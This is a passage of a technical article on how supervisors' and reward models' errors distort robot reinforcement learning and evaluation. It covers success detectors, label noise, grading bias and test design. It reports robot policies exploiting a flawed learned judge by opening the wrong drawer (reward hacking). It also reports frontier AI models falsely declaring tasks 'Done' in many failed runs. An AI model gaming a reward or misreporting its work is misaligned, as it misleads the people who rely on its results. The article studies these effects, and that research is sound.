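This explains the failure on the broad task better than the slow start on the narrow one. HIL-SERL also solved tasks in which the robot had to pick up a cable or a dashboard part, so grasping alone isn't an obstacle. Other differences may matter. The simulated robots had exact positions instead of camera images, and Ankile and colleagues added takeover steps to the demonstration store only if the episode succeeded, whereas HIL-SERL adds them all. Luo and colleagues didn't test starting help after the robot's first successes, and neither study varied when takeovers began under the other's conditions.

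The human corrections on the broad task were still useful for imitation. Ankile and colleagues trained a policy by imitation in rounds, choosing starting positions where the robot had failed or had little experience, and it reached 86% with 68,000 recorded steps. Ordinary HG-DAgger, with random starting positions, came within about eight points of that. On this task imitation far outperformed HIL-SERL's method, the reverse of the result on the real robots. If a robot can't yet earn any reward alone and its starting positions vary widely, it may be better to train it to imitate the corrections first and use reinforcement learning once it begins to succeed.

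## Success detectors trained on people's labels

A laboratory can train a success detector on a few minutes of images that a supervisor has labelled, then have the detector label the rest. If the supervisor mislabels any of those images, the detector can repeat the mistake when it judges every later attempt that looks similar.

In HIL-SERL, which shows the usual procedure, a neural network learns from the supervisor's images, about 200 labelled 1 and 1,000 labelled 0, to turn a camera image o into a score p(o) between 0 and 1. The standard training penalty is −log p(o) for an image labelled 1 and −log(1 − p(o)) for an image labelled 0, so a wrong score close to 0 or 1 gets a far larger penalty than a wrong score near 0.5. If images look alike but have different labels, the score with the lowest total penalty is the share labelled 1.

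During practice, the detector scores the new image at every step. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system records a reward of 1 and terminates the episode. A single false positive therefore sets the critic's target to 1 and stops the robot before it can finish the task or visibly fail.

HIL-SERL's detectors were 95% to 99% accurate and RoboCat's about 90%, but accuracy alone doesn't show how well a detector will work in training. If the test images had the same mix as HIL-SERL's training images, a detector that never reported success would still be right 83% of the time. At 97% accuracy, 36 of 1,200 images would be misclassified. Those errors could all be missed successes (18% of the successes), which would slow learning, or false reports of success (3.6% of the failures), which could ruin it. If a detector wrongly reported success on just 1% of unfinished images, independently at each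 step, 63% of failed 100-step attempts would earn a reward. HIL-SERL's robots passed all their final tests, so their detectors probably made most of their errors close to real successes, where giving a reward a few steps early or late matters less.

### One labelling error, repeated

A supervisor who labels every attempt by hand may accept a plug resting on the rim once and reject it the next time. A detector with a threshold is more consistent. Suppose the supervisor labelled 20 of 30 similar training images of a plug on the rim as successes. The detector learns to give such images a score of about 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5, it rewards the robot every time the plug is on the rim, so an error that the supervisor made two-thirds of the time now happens every time. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would stop the detector from rewarding any of these attempts.

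A high threshold therefore protects against inconsistent mistakes. It doesn't help if the supervisor labelled all 30 images as successes, because the score is then close to 1. It can also block real successes. If the gripper hides a seated plug and the supervisor labelled only 80% of those images as successes, the score is 0.80 and the detector never gives a reward for that view.

Training steers the robot towards whatever the detector rewards. If the detector rewards a plug on the rim, it does the same harm as a supervisor who always calls success too early. The robot gets more reward for stopping there than for finishing, and it never practises the final push.

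A robot can learn a reward model's mistakes even while it gets better at the task. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), a different team from HIL-SERL's, tested this with a robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opened the upper one instead. They continued training a partly trained policy in simulation with different sources of reward. One was the simulator's exact record of the drawers. The others were Robometer and RoboReward-8B, general-purpose models that score a recording against a written instruction. The team then ran most of the trained policies on a real arm without further training, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

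| Reward used in training | Right drawer, simulation | Wrong drawer only, simulation | Right drawer, real arm | Wrong drawer only, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Robometer with edited images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

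With Robometer, success in simulation rose by about ten percentage points, but policies also opened the wrong drawer almost eleven points more often, which someone looking only at the success rate would have missed. On the real arm, policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer 14.2 points more often than those trained with the simulator's record. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 25 points, so it is fairly clear that the error became more common, but not by how much.

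Luo and colleagues explain this with a result about training methods that limit how far the new policy can move from the old one. In the ideal case,

new probability of an outcome ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the policy back. An outcome becomes more common at first if its average score is higher than that of the outcomes it can replace. It doesn't need to score higher than success.

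Suppose, with made-up scores, that successes average 0.80, wrong-drawer attempts 0.75 and all other failures 0.20. If their starting shares are 17%, 14% and 69% and β is 0.5, the new shares are about 34%, 25% and 41%. The shares of successes and wrong-drawer attempts both rise, while the share of attempts that achieved little falls.

The same mixture makes the judge look accurate. A common measure of accuracy is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. With wrong drawers as the only failures, it was 0.539, barely better than chance. Wrong drawers made up only about 17% of the failures, so the overall AUROC mostly reflected the easier failures, for which it works out at about 0.91.

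Robometer's published training procedure also uses the model to end an episode when its estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, the estimate exceeded this threshold for 89% of wrong-drawer attempts and 73% of real successes. Training with the full procedure again increased both wrong-drawer attempts and real successes.

These judges weren't trained on one supervisor's labels for this task, so the experiment doesn't measure the harm from a person's labelling mistakes. But the rule depends only on the scores, and it is simple when the detector gives a reward of 0 or 1. If we ignore discounting, the average reward for a type of failure is the share of those failures that the detector labels as successes. If the robot is currently rewarded on 10% of its attempts, training will initially favour any type of failure that the detector rewards more than 10%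 of the time. Leaving the plug on the rim could easily be rewarded more often than the robot's average attempt early in training, when most other attempts end with the plug nowhere near the socket.

A laboratory could check for this before training by recording attempts by the starting policy, having someone sort the failures by type, and comparing each type's average reward with the overall average. Luo and colleagues report that their version of this check predicted correctly in all nine studies where they ran it. In one task, the robot had to stack a particular cube next to a decoy, and they predicted which of three arrangements would cause trouble. Training with Robometer raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement but not in the other two.

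To fix this, they edited the images before scoring them. The simulator redrew each recording with every object not named in the instruction back in its original place, so opening the upper drawer no longer looked like progress. This eliminated nearly all of the extra cases in which the robot opened the wrong drawer. It wouldn't help with the plug, because a crooked plug and a seated one are the same object in slightly different positions.

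### A noisy reward that still worked

In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a real robot arm on data with many suspect rewards, and it still learned something useful. The arm had to search cluttered shelves for a toy using a camera on its wrist. An object-detection program, rather than a person, computed the reward at every step. It gave up to 0.8 points for bringing the toy closer to the desired part of the image and making it appear larger, and a bonus of 10 once the toy overlapped that part.

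The toy was always out of view at the start, so a large reward early in an episode suggested that the program had mistaken something else for it. Hu and colleagues flagged an episode as mislabelled if the reward exceeded 5 during the first 30% of its steps.

| Dataset | Episodes flagged | Search score | Toy picked up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshelf, first version | 2.7% | 92.4% | 44.4% |
| Bookshelf, second version | 68.8% | 81.3% | 44.4% |
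| Shelf and cabinet | 23.8% | 78.2% | 40.0% |
| Complex scene, mixed demonstrators | 12.8% | 54.8% | 20.0% |
| Complex scene, one expert | 6.0% | 73.2% | 50.0% |

The search score gives credit for getting the toy into view, keeping it there and approaching it. A separate general-purpose policy then tried to pick the toy up. On the second bookshelf, where the rule flagged more than two-thirds of the episodes, a policy that simply imitated the successful demonstrations had a search score of 47.7%. The general-purpose policy picked up the toy in 16.7% of those trials.

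The rewards therefore seem to have helped despite the errors, although each pickup rate comes from only about 20 trials. The 68.8% may overstate the noise, because the rule would flag a demonstrator who found the toy quickly, and one bad frame was enough to flag a whole episode. Hu and colleagues conclude that cleaner data led to better searching, but the table only weakly supports this, because the scenes and demonstrators changed along with the noise.

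The training method probably explains why this robot coped better than the one with the drawers. The search policies learned entirely from recorded demonstrations. The algorithm imitated the recorded actions and gave more weight to those that the critic rated highly, so a false reward could only make the robot copy the wrong part of a demonstration more closely. The robot did not practise during training, so it could not discover what fooled the program and do it more often. The drawer policy practised for 40 rounds of 126 attempts, and in every round it could shift towards actions that the judge wrongly rewarded.

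### Updating the detector from the supervisor's confirmations

A detector that works at first may fail when the lighting or the table changes. In a typical system, the supervisor can still confirm successes by hand, but these confirmations don't correct the detector. *EvoHIL* uses the confirmations to retrain the detector while the robot practises.

A confirmation brings a reward and ends the episode. Without a confirmation, the detector's score must exceed 0.95 for two frames in a row. If the detector had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each frame, the chance of two in a row during a failed 100-step attempt would be about 1%, compared with 63% for at least one false alarm. In practice the benefit is smaller, because neighbouring frames usually look alike. The robot that searched for toys used a similar rule, switching to the pickup policy only after two consecutive detections.

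*EvoHIL* updates the detector as follows:

1. It labels a frame 1 if the supervisor confirmed success at that moment, and 0 otherwise. A frame gets a 0 even if the detector itself has just reported success and earned the robot a reward. This prevents a confident false alarm from becoming evidence for itself.
2. It makes extra copies of the confirmed frames with random crops and changes in colour, and draws five unconfirmed frames for each confirmed one.
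3. It trains a new detector on these frames, with a small penalty for departing from the original detector's scores.
4. It tests the new detector on a quarter of the data, which it held back from training. The new version must reach a balanced accuracy of 92%. This is the average of its accuracy on confirmed frames and its accuracy on unconfirmed ones, so a detector that always answers "no" scores only 50%.
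5. If the new version passes, the system moves the settings of the detector in use 10% of the way towards it. Seven such updates towards the same target would cover about half the distance.

The paper calls the confirmed frames trusted positives and the others weak negatives, because a missing confirmation doesn't prove failure. The supervisor may have been slow or distracted, or the detector may have ended the episode first. If C means that the supervisor confirmed success and Y means that the robot really succeeded, then

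Pr(C given o) = q(o) × Pr(Y given o)

where q(o) is the chance that the supervisor confirms a real success that looks like image o. The detector learns to predict the left-hand side, but the robot needs to know Pr(Y given o).

If q, the probability that the supervisor confirms a success, is the same for every image, missed successes do little harm, because they shrink every probability by the same factor and leave the order unchanged. If q varies, the order can change. Suppose the gripper hides the socket in one image, and 90% of attempts that look like this have succeeded. The supervisor is unsure and confirms only 30% of those successes, so the detector learns a probability of 0.27. In another image the view is clear but the plug may be slightly loose. Only 50% of attempts that look like this have succeeded, but the supervisor confirms 80% of those successes, so the detector learns a probability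 of 0.40. The detector therefore gives the second image a higher score, even though that attempt is less likely to have succeeded, because the supervisor confirms more of the successes that look like it.

Slow confirmations could also make the detector miss successes. Suppose a supervisor confirms success half a second late in every 100-step episode. At ten steps a second, each episode then contributes one frame of a seated plug labelled 1 and about five labelled 0. If training draws five unconfirmed frames for each confirmed one and applies no other weighting, the detector would learn to score a seated plug at about 0.80, below the 0.95 threshold. It would then stop giving rewards, and the supervisor would have to confirm every success. This wastes the supervisor's time, but it is safer than rewarding failures.

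False confirmations are more dangerous. The formula holds only if the supervisor never confirms a failure; otherwise it would need a second term for false successes, as in the earlier formula for labelled success rates. If the supervisor confirms a success when the plug is only on the rim, the system treats the image as a trusted positive and makes extra copies of it. The accuracy test doesn't protect against this, because the same supervisor labels the frames it uses. The system also leaves the rewards in its stored data unchanged, so the critic keeps learning from false successes even after the detector is corrected.

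The experiments used physical robot arms, and real people confirmed successes. The group tracked the detector's balanced accuracy on a low-cost arm during two tasks, changing the scene twice in each, and treated the supervisor's confirmations as the correct answers.

| Task | Updated detector at the end | Original detector after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a piece of candy | about 96% | fell to about 46% |
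| Stowing a medicine box | about 91% | fell to about 40% |

The updated detector got worse after scene changes and then recovered. In the medicine-box task, its score dropped to about 65% after one change. The original detector ended up no better than guessing. However, each curve comes from a single run, and the test frames came from the same growing collection that supplied the training data. The figures also measure agreement with the supervisor's confirmations, not with what happened. If a supervisor always confirmed crooked plugs as successes, a detector that accepted them too would score highly.

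The robot's success rate is a more direct test. Under changed lighting, the complete system succeeded 93% of the time with the candy and 73% with the medicine box, compared with 70% and 47% without the detector updates. These tests used one selected policy for each version, so luck in training could account for some of the gap, but the complete system did much better in both tasks. The updates probably helped, although nobody counted how many of the confirmations were wrong.

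### Training without human takeovers

*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the supervisor's takeovers with fixed rules. Its system, AutoSERL, starts with one recorded demonstration and uses a section of the demonstrated path as a guide, moving that section forward as the attempt proceeds. If the robot's hand strays more than 2 cm from the section, a motion planner brings it back to within 5 mm, unless that would mean going backwards. If the hand makes almost no progress along the path for 20 steps while working on the object, the system moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. Once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the system switches off all help.

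The group measured how long the robot had to practise before it succeeded in 50 out of 50 tests. AutoSERL needed 8 minutes to learn to insert a USB plug, compared with 6 for HIL-SERL, which had 20 demonstrations and a human who could take over. The two systems took the same time to learn to insert a power plug (8 minutes) and open a drawer (45 minutes). AutoSERL was faster to learn three tasks that involved hanging an object on a hook, taking 25 to 35 minutes compared with 48 to 70.

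These results from real robots suggest that simple rules can replace a person's takeovers in some tasks. But the conditions suited the rules. A single path was a good guide because the starting positions didn't vary in this comparison and each task involved one object in the robot's hand and one target. A different human operator might also have trained HIL-SERL faster or slower.

The rules made some of the same mistakes as people. When the group left the automatic help on throughout the drawer task, performance peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined. Liu and colleagues think that the robot came to rely on the corrections, or that the system misclassified small, careful movements as being stuck. Human supervisors make a similar misjudgment when they take over from a slow but competent robot. When the group removed only the routine for freeing a stuck robot, training went worse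 than with no interventions, because the remaining rule sometimes guided the robot into positions where it was likely to get stuck.

AutoSERL's critic also depended on a person's judgement of which attempts had worked, since the paper describes the rewards as "manually annotated". Episodes ended as soon as the task succeeded, so someone or something had to recognise success during practice. The study doesn't show that a robot can learn without human labels, and it doesn't report how many labels were wrong.

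### Models that declare their own work finished

A capable AI model can also control the robot and decide when the task is done. Two simulation studies of frontier models counted how often the models stopped too soon. A program scored the models by the final positions of the objects, not by the models' claims, and no model learned from the results.

In *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), six models controlled a two-armed robot through a panel of buttons and camera views. The models had to follow unusual rules, such as stacking blocks in a particular order, and could press "Done" or "Give up" at any time. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra succeeded most often, but only in about a quarter of their runs. Opus 5.5 declared the task done in 56% of its failed runs. Astra did so in 24%, because it usually gave up instead. The other four models ranged from 26% to 56%.

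A training system that used "Done" as its success label would record many failures as successes. If every successful run ended with "Done", about 60% of Opus 5.5's declarations and 40% of Astra's would have been wrong. The models' success rates were almost the same, but the quality of their labels would differ greatly. Giving up when in doubt forfeits some attempts but keeps the labels more accurate.

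*Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang, 2026) reports far fewer premature claims in a set of tasks that Astra could mostly do. Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 episodes. In 25 of the 63 failures, it declared the task complete before the checking program had registered a success.

Of those 25 failures, 23 came from a task in which the robot had to move a cube the way a demonstration showed. When the demonstration showed the cube being pushed, the program also required the gripper to be open at the end. In all 23 cases, Astra's last gripper command was to close it, and in 11 the robot was still holding the stick it had pushed with. In one recorded example, the model described the cube as centred on the target and stopped. Some of these errors may therefore have happened because the definition of success included a hidden condition,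 not because the model misread the images. A human supervisor who didn't know about the condition would probably have pressed "success" too.

In both studies, the models judged their own work, and no person judged the same episodes from the same images, so the results don't show whether a model would supervise better or worse than a human. Jedlicki and colleagues cite a human success rate of 90.5%, slightly below Astra's 92.1%, but the people chose from a menu of ready-made skills while the model directed the arm's movements. Those rates also measure task completion rather than accuracy in recognising success. To compare people and models as supervisors, a laboratory would have to show both the same recordings of another robot and check their labels against an independent measurement.

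## How supervisors' errors distort the final test

People usually score the finished robot as well, often the same people who trained it. Their errors in this final test can hide or exaggerate the harm that errors did in training.

Suppose a supervisor marks 70% of the plugs left on the rim as successes, both in training and in the final test. A robot trained on these labels inserts the plug in half of its test attempts and leaves it on the rim in the other half, so the supervisor records a success rate of 50% + 0.7 × 50%, or 85%. A second robot, trained on correct labels, inserts the plug in 80% of its attempts and drops it in plain view in the rest. Its recorded success rate is 80%, so it ranks below the first robot even though it inserts the plug more often.

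The harm can also look larger than it is. Suppose a supervisor who overlooks hidden insertions trains a robot to an 80% success rate, when correct labels would have brought it to 90%. If the supervisor also overlooks a tenth of the robot's successes in the test, the robot scores 72%, and the loss looks like 18 percentage points instead of 10.

### Working back to the true success rate

A laboratory that knows how often its grader is wrong can correct the score. Solving the earlier formula for the labelled success rate gives the true rate p:

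p = (q − FP) / (1 − FN − FP)

Here q is the observed success rate, and FP and FN are now the grader's false-success and false-failure rates. If the grader records a 90% success rate, passes 5% of failures and fails 2% of successes, the true rate is 0.85 / 0.93, or about 91.4%. The correction is small because wrongly failed successes take only about 1.8 points off the score and wrongly passed failures add about 0.4. With the same grader, an observed rate of 20% would correspond to a true rate of about 16%, because most attempts would be failures and the grader would have more chances to pass one by mistake.

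To find the error rates, the laboratory needs many attempts with a known outcome, such as insertions checked with an electrical contact in the socket. If the grader marks 2 out of 100 known successes as failures, the true error rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 7%. That uncertainty alone puts the corrected success rate between 90% and 97%.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) applies the same correction to a person checking photograph labels. On control images with known answers, the annotator never called a correct label wrong but missed 29% of the wrong ones. The correction therefore raises the count of wrong labels by about 41%. The errors of a person grading a robot could be just as one-sided, and a single accuracy figure wouldn't show it.

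The known attempts should also come from the robot under test. In the example with the rim, the same supervisor passes 70% of one robot's failures and none of the other's, so error rates measured on one robot would give the wrong correction for the other.

### Errors that favour one robot

Suppose policies A and B both succeed in 70% of their tests. The grader judges B correctly but passes a tenth of A's failures, perhaps because A is the laboratory's new method. A then scores 73% (70% + 0.1 × 30%), while B scores 70%.

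With 50 tests of each policy, chance alone often produces a gap of more than three points, so a gap that size is weak evidence that one policy is better. Running more tests reduces the effect of chance but not the grader's bias. With about 1,700 tests of each policy, the same gap would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, even though the policies are equally good.

If the grader makes errors at the same rates for both policies, the errors only shrink a real difference, as random errors do in training. With the error rates from the first example, a true gap of 10 points becomes 9.3.

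### Written criteria and blind tests

When the standard for success is unclear, even experts who watch the same attempt in person can disagree about whether it succeeded. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recall that three of them watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink. The robot then hesitated above the table, put the cup down and tipped it over. Two of the researchers considered the attempt a failure and the third a success. This is one anecdote, so it can't show how common such disagreements are.

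They first recommend writing detailed success criteria before the test. For the ice, the criteria should require that the cup end up back on the table without tipping over. The person who designed the behaviour should write the criteria and someone else should apply them, which makes gaps in the wording easier to notice. The people who gave the demonstrations shouldn't grade either, since they know how to arrange the scene to help the robot. Testers should alternate the policies within one session, and the grader shouldn't know which one is running.

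Another of the group's examples shows why testers should alternate between policies. A shirt-folding policy had succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four starting arrangements. After someone reorganised the laboratory, it failed all eight attempts from the same arrangements. If the group had tested one policy before the reorganisation and another after it, they could easily have blamed the second policy for failures caused by the change in the room.

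Kress-Gazit and colleagues also recommend a rubric, a list of yes/no questions that the grader answers for each attempt. One of their pancake-flipping policies succeeded in only 4 of 23 attempts, but the rubric showed that it had flipped the pancake every time and usually failed to pick it up afterwards. Other rubrics give partial credit. In *FLORA* (2026), each step of a task has two to five fixed score levels, which leaves less room for personal scoring habits like those in the card-game experiment.

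In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), the people who wrote the rubric also did the grading. They didn't know which policy they were watching, and one person graded all the attempts at each task, which keeps the standard steady within a task. However, where the rubric is unclear, the grader may unknowingly rely on their memory of what it was meant to say, and no second person checks the same attempts.

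Blind grading prevents deliberate favouritism, but a grader who has watched a policy for weeks may recognise how it moves. It also doesn't stop graders from mistaking a plug resting on the socket's rim for an inserted one, because they can make that error without knowing which robot put it there.

### Ending a test

A test also needs rules for when to stop. Chi, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Manipulation Interface*, give a fairly complete set. They trained robots from demonstrations that people recorded with hand-held grippers, and an operator watched every test. A test ended for one of four reasons:

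- The operator thought the robot was about to do something dangerous.
- The robot detected a fault, such as a collision or excessive force, and stopped automatically.
- The time limit ran out. The group usually set it at three to five times the median duration of the task.
- The operator judged that the robot had succeeded.

If a typical insertion takes 10 seconds, this rule gives the robot 30 to 50 seconds, which leaves time to recover from a mistake.

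The success criteria settle many borderline cases in advance. A cup must stand upright on its saucer with the handle within 15 degrees of the required direction. A washed plate can have spots of ketchup smaller than 5 mm. Tossing an object into a bin counts as a success even if the object bounces out, provided it hit the bottom first. Chi and colleagues admit that some judgements remain subjective, and they published video of all their experiments so that others could check them.

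Two of the four reasons for stopping depend on the operator's judgement. If the operator declares success too early, the test ends before anyone can see that the plug isn't in. A laboratory could guard against this by recording for a few more seconds after each declared success.

The rule for when to stop a trial can change a score even when everyone agrees about what happened. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by a team at the Toyota Research Institute, compares policies on real robots and in simulation. The policies were better at turning a mug the right way up on the real robot, where an operator decided when to stop, than in simulation, where a fixed time limit applied. When the team cut off the real recordings at the simulation's time limit, the real robot's success rate was similarly low.

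Safety stops raise a different problem, because someone has to decide how to count them. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) count a test that an operator ends for safety as a failure with no progress. If the operator abandons a series of tests for safety, the remaining tests also score zero. One policy attempted a drawer task only once and got a success rate of 0%, because the 24 attempts it never made were also counted as failures. Its average success rate over five tasks with that robot was 30.4%, compared with 38% when the drawer task is left out.

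The 0% mostly reflects one operator's decision to stop, as Nguyen and colleagues note in their results. A laboratory may reasonably refuse to credit a robot that is too dangerous to test, but in a comparison of training methods it would be better to report safety stops separately.

### How often graders agree

Toyota researchers ran one of the few checks on people grading real robots. People who hadn't graded the original tests rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 attempts. The team reports a discrepancy of 2.31% for success and 6.25% for rubric questions overall. If the first figure is a share of the rechecked attempts, the two sets of graders disagreed about success in roughly 17 cases. The team also compared each recorded success with the rubric answers and corrected the grading of five attempts.

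*PROVE* (2026) reports that a second annotator agreed with the first on 95.4% of 1,000 randomly chosen attempts by simulated robots that move around and handle objects. If both annotators made independent errors at the same rate, each would have been wrong about 2.4% of the time. The true rate could be higher, because this comparison can't detect attempts that both annotators misjudged in the same way.

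Raters tend to agree less on borderline cases. In *PACER* (2026), a paper on robots that take computers apart, two raters agreed on all 100 cases when checking success labels, but on 93 of 100 when checking the label "near". Even the perfect result is compatible with a true disagreement rate of around 3%. A plug a millimetre out of its socket is more like the "near" cases, so the figures for clear successes probably overstate how reliable a grader is when judging many such plugs.

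Graders can also agree closely because of what they were told. *Eval-Actions* (2026) had ten experts score recordings of robots from 1 to 10. The reliability of a single expert's score was 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and averaging all ten raised it to 0.99. But the experts received the task's outcome along with the video, and task completion was part of what they scored. Some of the agreement may reflect that shared information.

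Laboratories can add safeguards without ten graders. *RoboDojo* (2026) averages the scores of three people who grade each real-robot recording independently, without knowing which policy produced it. It also publishes the videos and scores for its leaderboard and lets people appeal against errors. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) makes people compare ten pairs of videos with known answers before they can grade, and excludes anyone who gets more than two wrong. This test is too short to exclude inaccurate graders reliably, since a person who is right only 70% of the time would still pass it 38% of the time.

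A computer's record of the outcome isn't always reliable either. In *PROVE*, an automatic judge disagreed with the simulators' own success checks on 8,677 attempts. Annotators who watched recordings of these attempts without seeing either verdict agreed with the automatic judge in 95.4% of cases. A programmed rule can therefore misjudge thousands of attempts in the same way, though this doesn't show that the simulators were usually wrong, because the annotators reviewed only disputed cases.

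The wording of success criteria matters for automatic reviewers too. *RoboLineage* (2026) set its criteria before scoring and checked them in two trial runs. It reports that vague or wrong criteria lowered the quality of its reviews.

### Comparisons across laboratories

Running the tests at many sites reduces the influence of any one grader. For *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) organised 612 comparisons at seven universities. In each comparison, an evaluator chose a task and ran two unnamed policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions. The evaluator scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100, said which policy was better and explained why.

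The evaluators then scored the five remaining policies on the same tasks, which gave 4,284 attempts in total. The ranking from the paired comparisons matched the ranking from this larger set better than a conventional test with 44 attempts per policy did. However, the paired comparisons, unlike the conventional test, used the same evaluators and tasks as the larger set, so any grading habits would affect both rankings and could make them agree more.

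Evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score but still preferred one, for example because it moved more quickly or confidently. So a preference can reward style even when only the result matters, such as whether a plug is in its socket. Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting both progress scores and preferences. They didn't test the effect of deliberately misleading answers from evaluators.

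*RoboColosseum* extends this approach to 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, with paid operators as graders. To see whether the ranking depended on the site, Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the sites into two groups and ranked the models separately in each. For two types of robot, the two rankings agreed on the order of about 85% of model pairs. For a low-cost arm, they agreed on only 59%, when guessing would give about 50%. Even 85% agreement doesn't show that the rankings are accurate, because operators at different sites may make the same errors.

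### Counting the cost of training

A robot's final success rate doesn't show how much effort its training took. Supervisors' errors can double the training time without changing that rate, so a laboratory needs to record the effort as well.

| Measure | What to count | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Robot steps | Every action in training, including those under human control | Resets and pauses |
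| Robot hours | All the time that training occupies the robot, including resets and repairs | Whether a person had to be there |
| Supervisor hours | Everyone's time spent demonstrating, watching, labelling, resetting and reviewing | How demanding the work was |
| Takeovers | Their number and the share of steps under human control | Whether they were necessary |
| Discarded episodes | Every episode left out of the data, with the reason | What those episodes could have taught the robot |

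These measures can give very different impressions of the same run. HIL-SERL's Jenga run had 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes of movement at ten steps a second, but it took an hour and a quarter. The number of takeovers can also mislead, since one long takeover may involve more human control than ten nudges. Ankile and colleagues report both operator hours and the share of steps under human control, which is more informative than the number of takeovers alone.

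Laboratories can also use the measures to compare a method that saves robot time with one that saves supervisor time. Suppose one method reaches a 90% success rate in two robot hours with a supervisor present throughout, and another reaches the same rate in five robot hours but needs only one supervisor hour. The two cost the same if an hour of the supervisor's time costs three times as much as an hour of the robot's. If the supervisor's time costs more than that, the second method is cheaper.

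Graders should take the same care when they discard attempts in the final test. If a robot succeeds in 70 out of 100 attempts and the grader discards four of its failures as equipment faults, its score rises to about 73%. This three-point rise is as large as the false advantage in the earlier example, and it can occur even if every label is correct. The grader should therefore decide whether a fault spoiled an attempt without knowing how the attempt ended.

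### An experiment to isolate the supervisor's errors

A laboratory could measure the harm from wrong success labels by training robots on the same episodes with two sets of labels:

1. Several supervisors train robots to insert a plug in the usual way. The system records everything, including the view from an extra camera and the signal from an electrical contact in the socket. The supervisors and the robots don't receive either.
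2. Two reviewers replay every episode, with the extra view, and mark the outcome and the moment of success according to written criteria. They don't see the supervisors' labels. A third reviewer settles disagreements, and the electrical contact provides a check on all three.
3. The laboratory makes two copies of the data, one with the supervisors' labels and one with the reviewed labels. It trains ten policies on each copy, with the same settings but different random starts.
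4. People who took no part in the supervision or the review test all 20 policies in a random order, without knowing which labels each one learned from. The electrical contact decides whether the plug is in.

The review at Toyota resembles the second step, but its purpose was to check test results, not to retrain the policies.

Comparing the labels would show how often supervisors were wrong, at which stage of training and in which situations. The experiment would be more informative with a third copy of the data, in which the reviewed labels are changed at random to include as many false successes and false failures as the supervisors made. If policies trained on the supervisors' labels did worse than policies trained on this third copy, the pattern of the errors would be causing harm beyond that caused by their number.

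To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 80% to 70% success, the laboratory would need about 290 tests for each set of labels. Testing each of the 20 policies 30 times would provide 300 per set and take five hours, at 30 seconds per test including the reset. The calculation treats all the tests as independent, so if policies trained on the same labels differ widely, the laboratory will need to train more of them.

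Correcting a label sometimes means correcting the done flag too. If a supervisor ended an episode because the plug on the rim looked seated, the reviewed record should contain a reward of 0 and a truncation, since the robot could still have pushed the plug in. Reviewers can't repair a premature stop this way, and measuring that error requires the randomly continued attempts described earlier.

Experiments that train robots on fixed recordings would probably underestimate the harm, because a robot that doesn't practise can't learn, as the drawer-opening robot did, to repeat whatever earns a false reward.

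A second experiment could therefore train robots live. Supervisors would label every episode, but only half of the robots would learn from these labels, while the other half would learn from the electrical contact. If every episode ran for the same number of steps, as in the Jenga task, the supervisors couldn't tell from when it ended which signal the robot was using. Any difference between the two groups in the final tests would then include the effect of the supervisors' errors on the robots' later practice.
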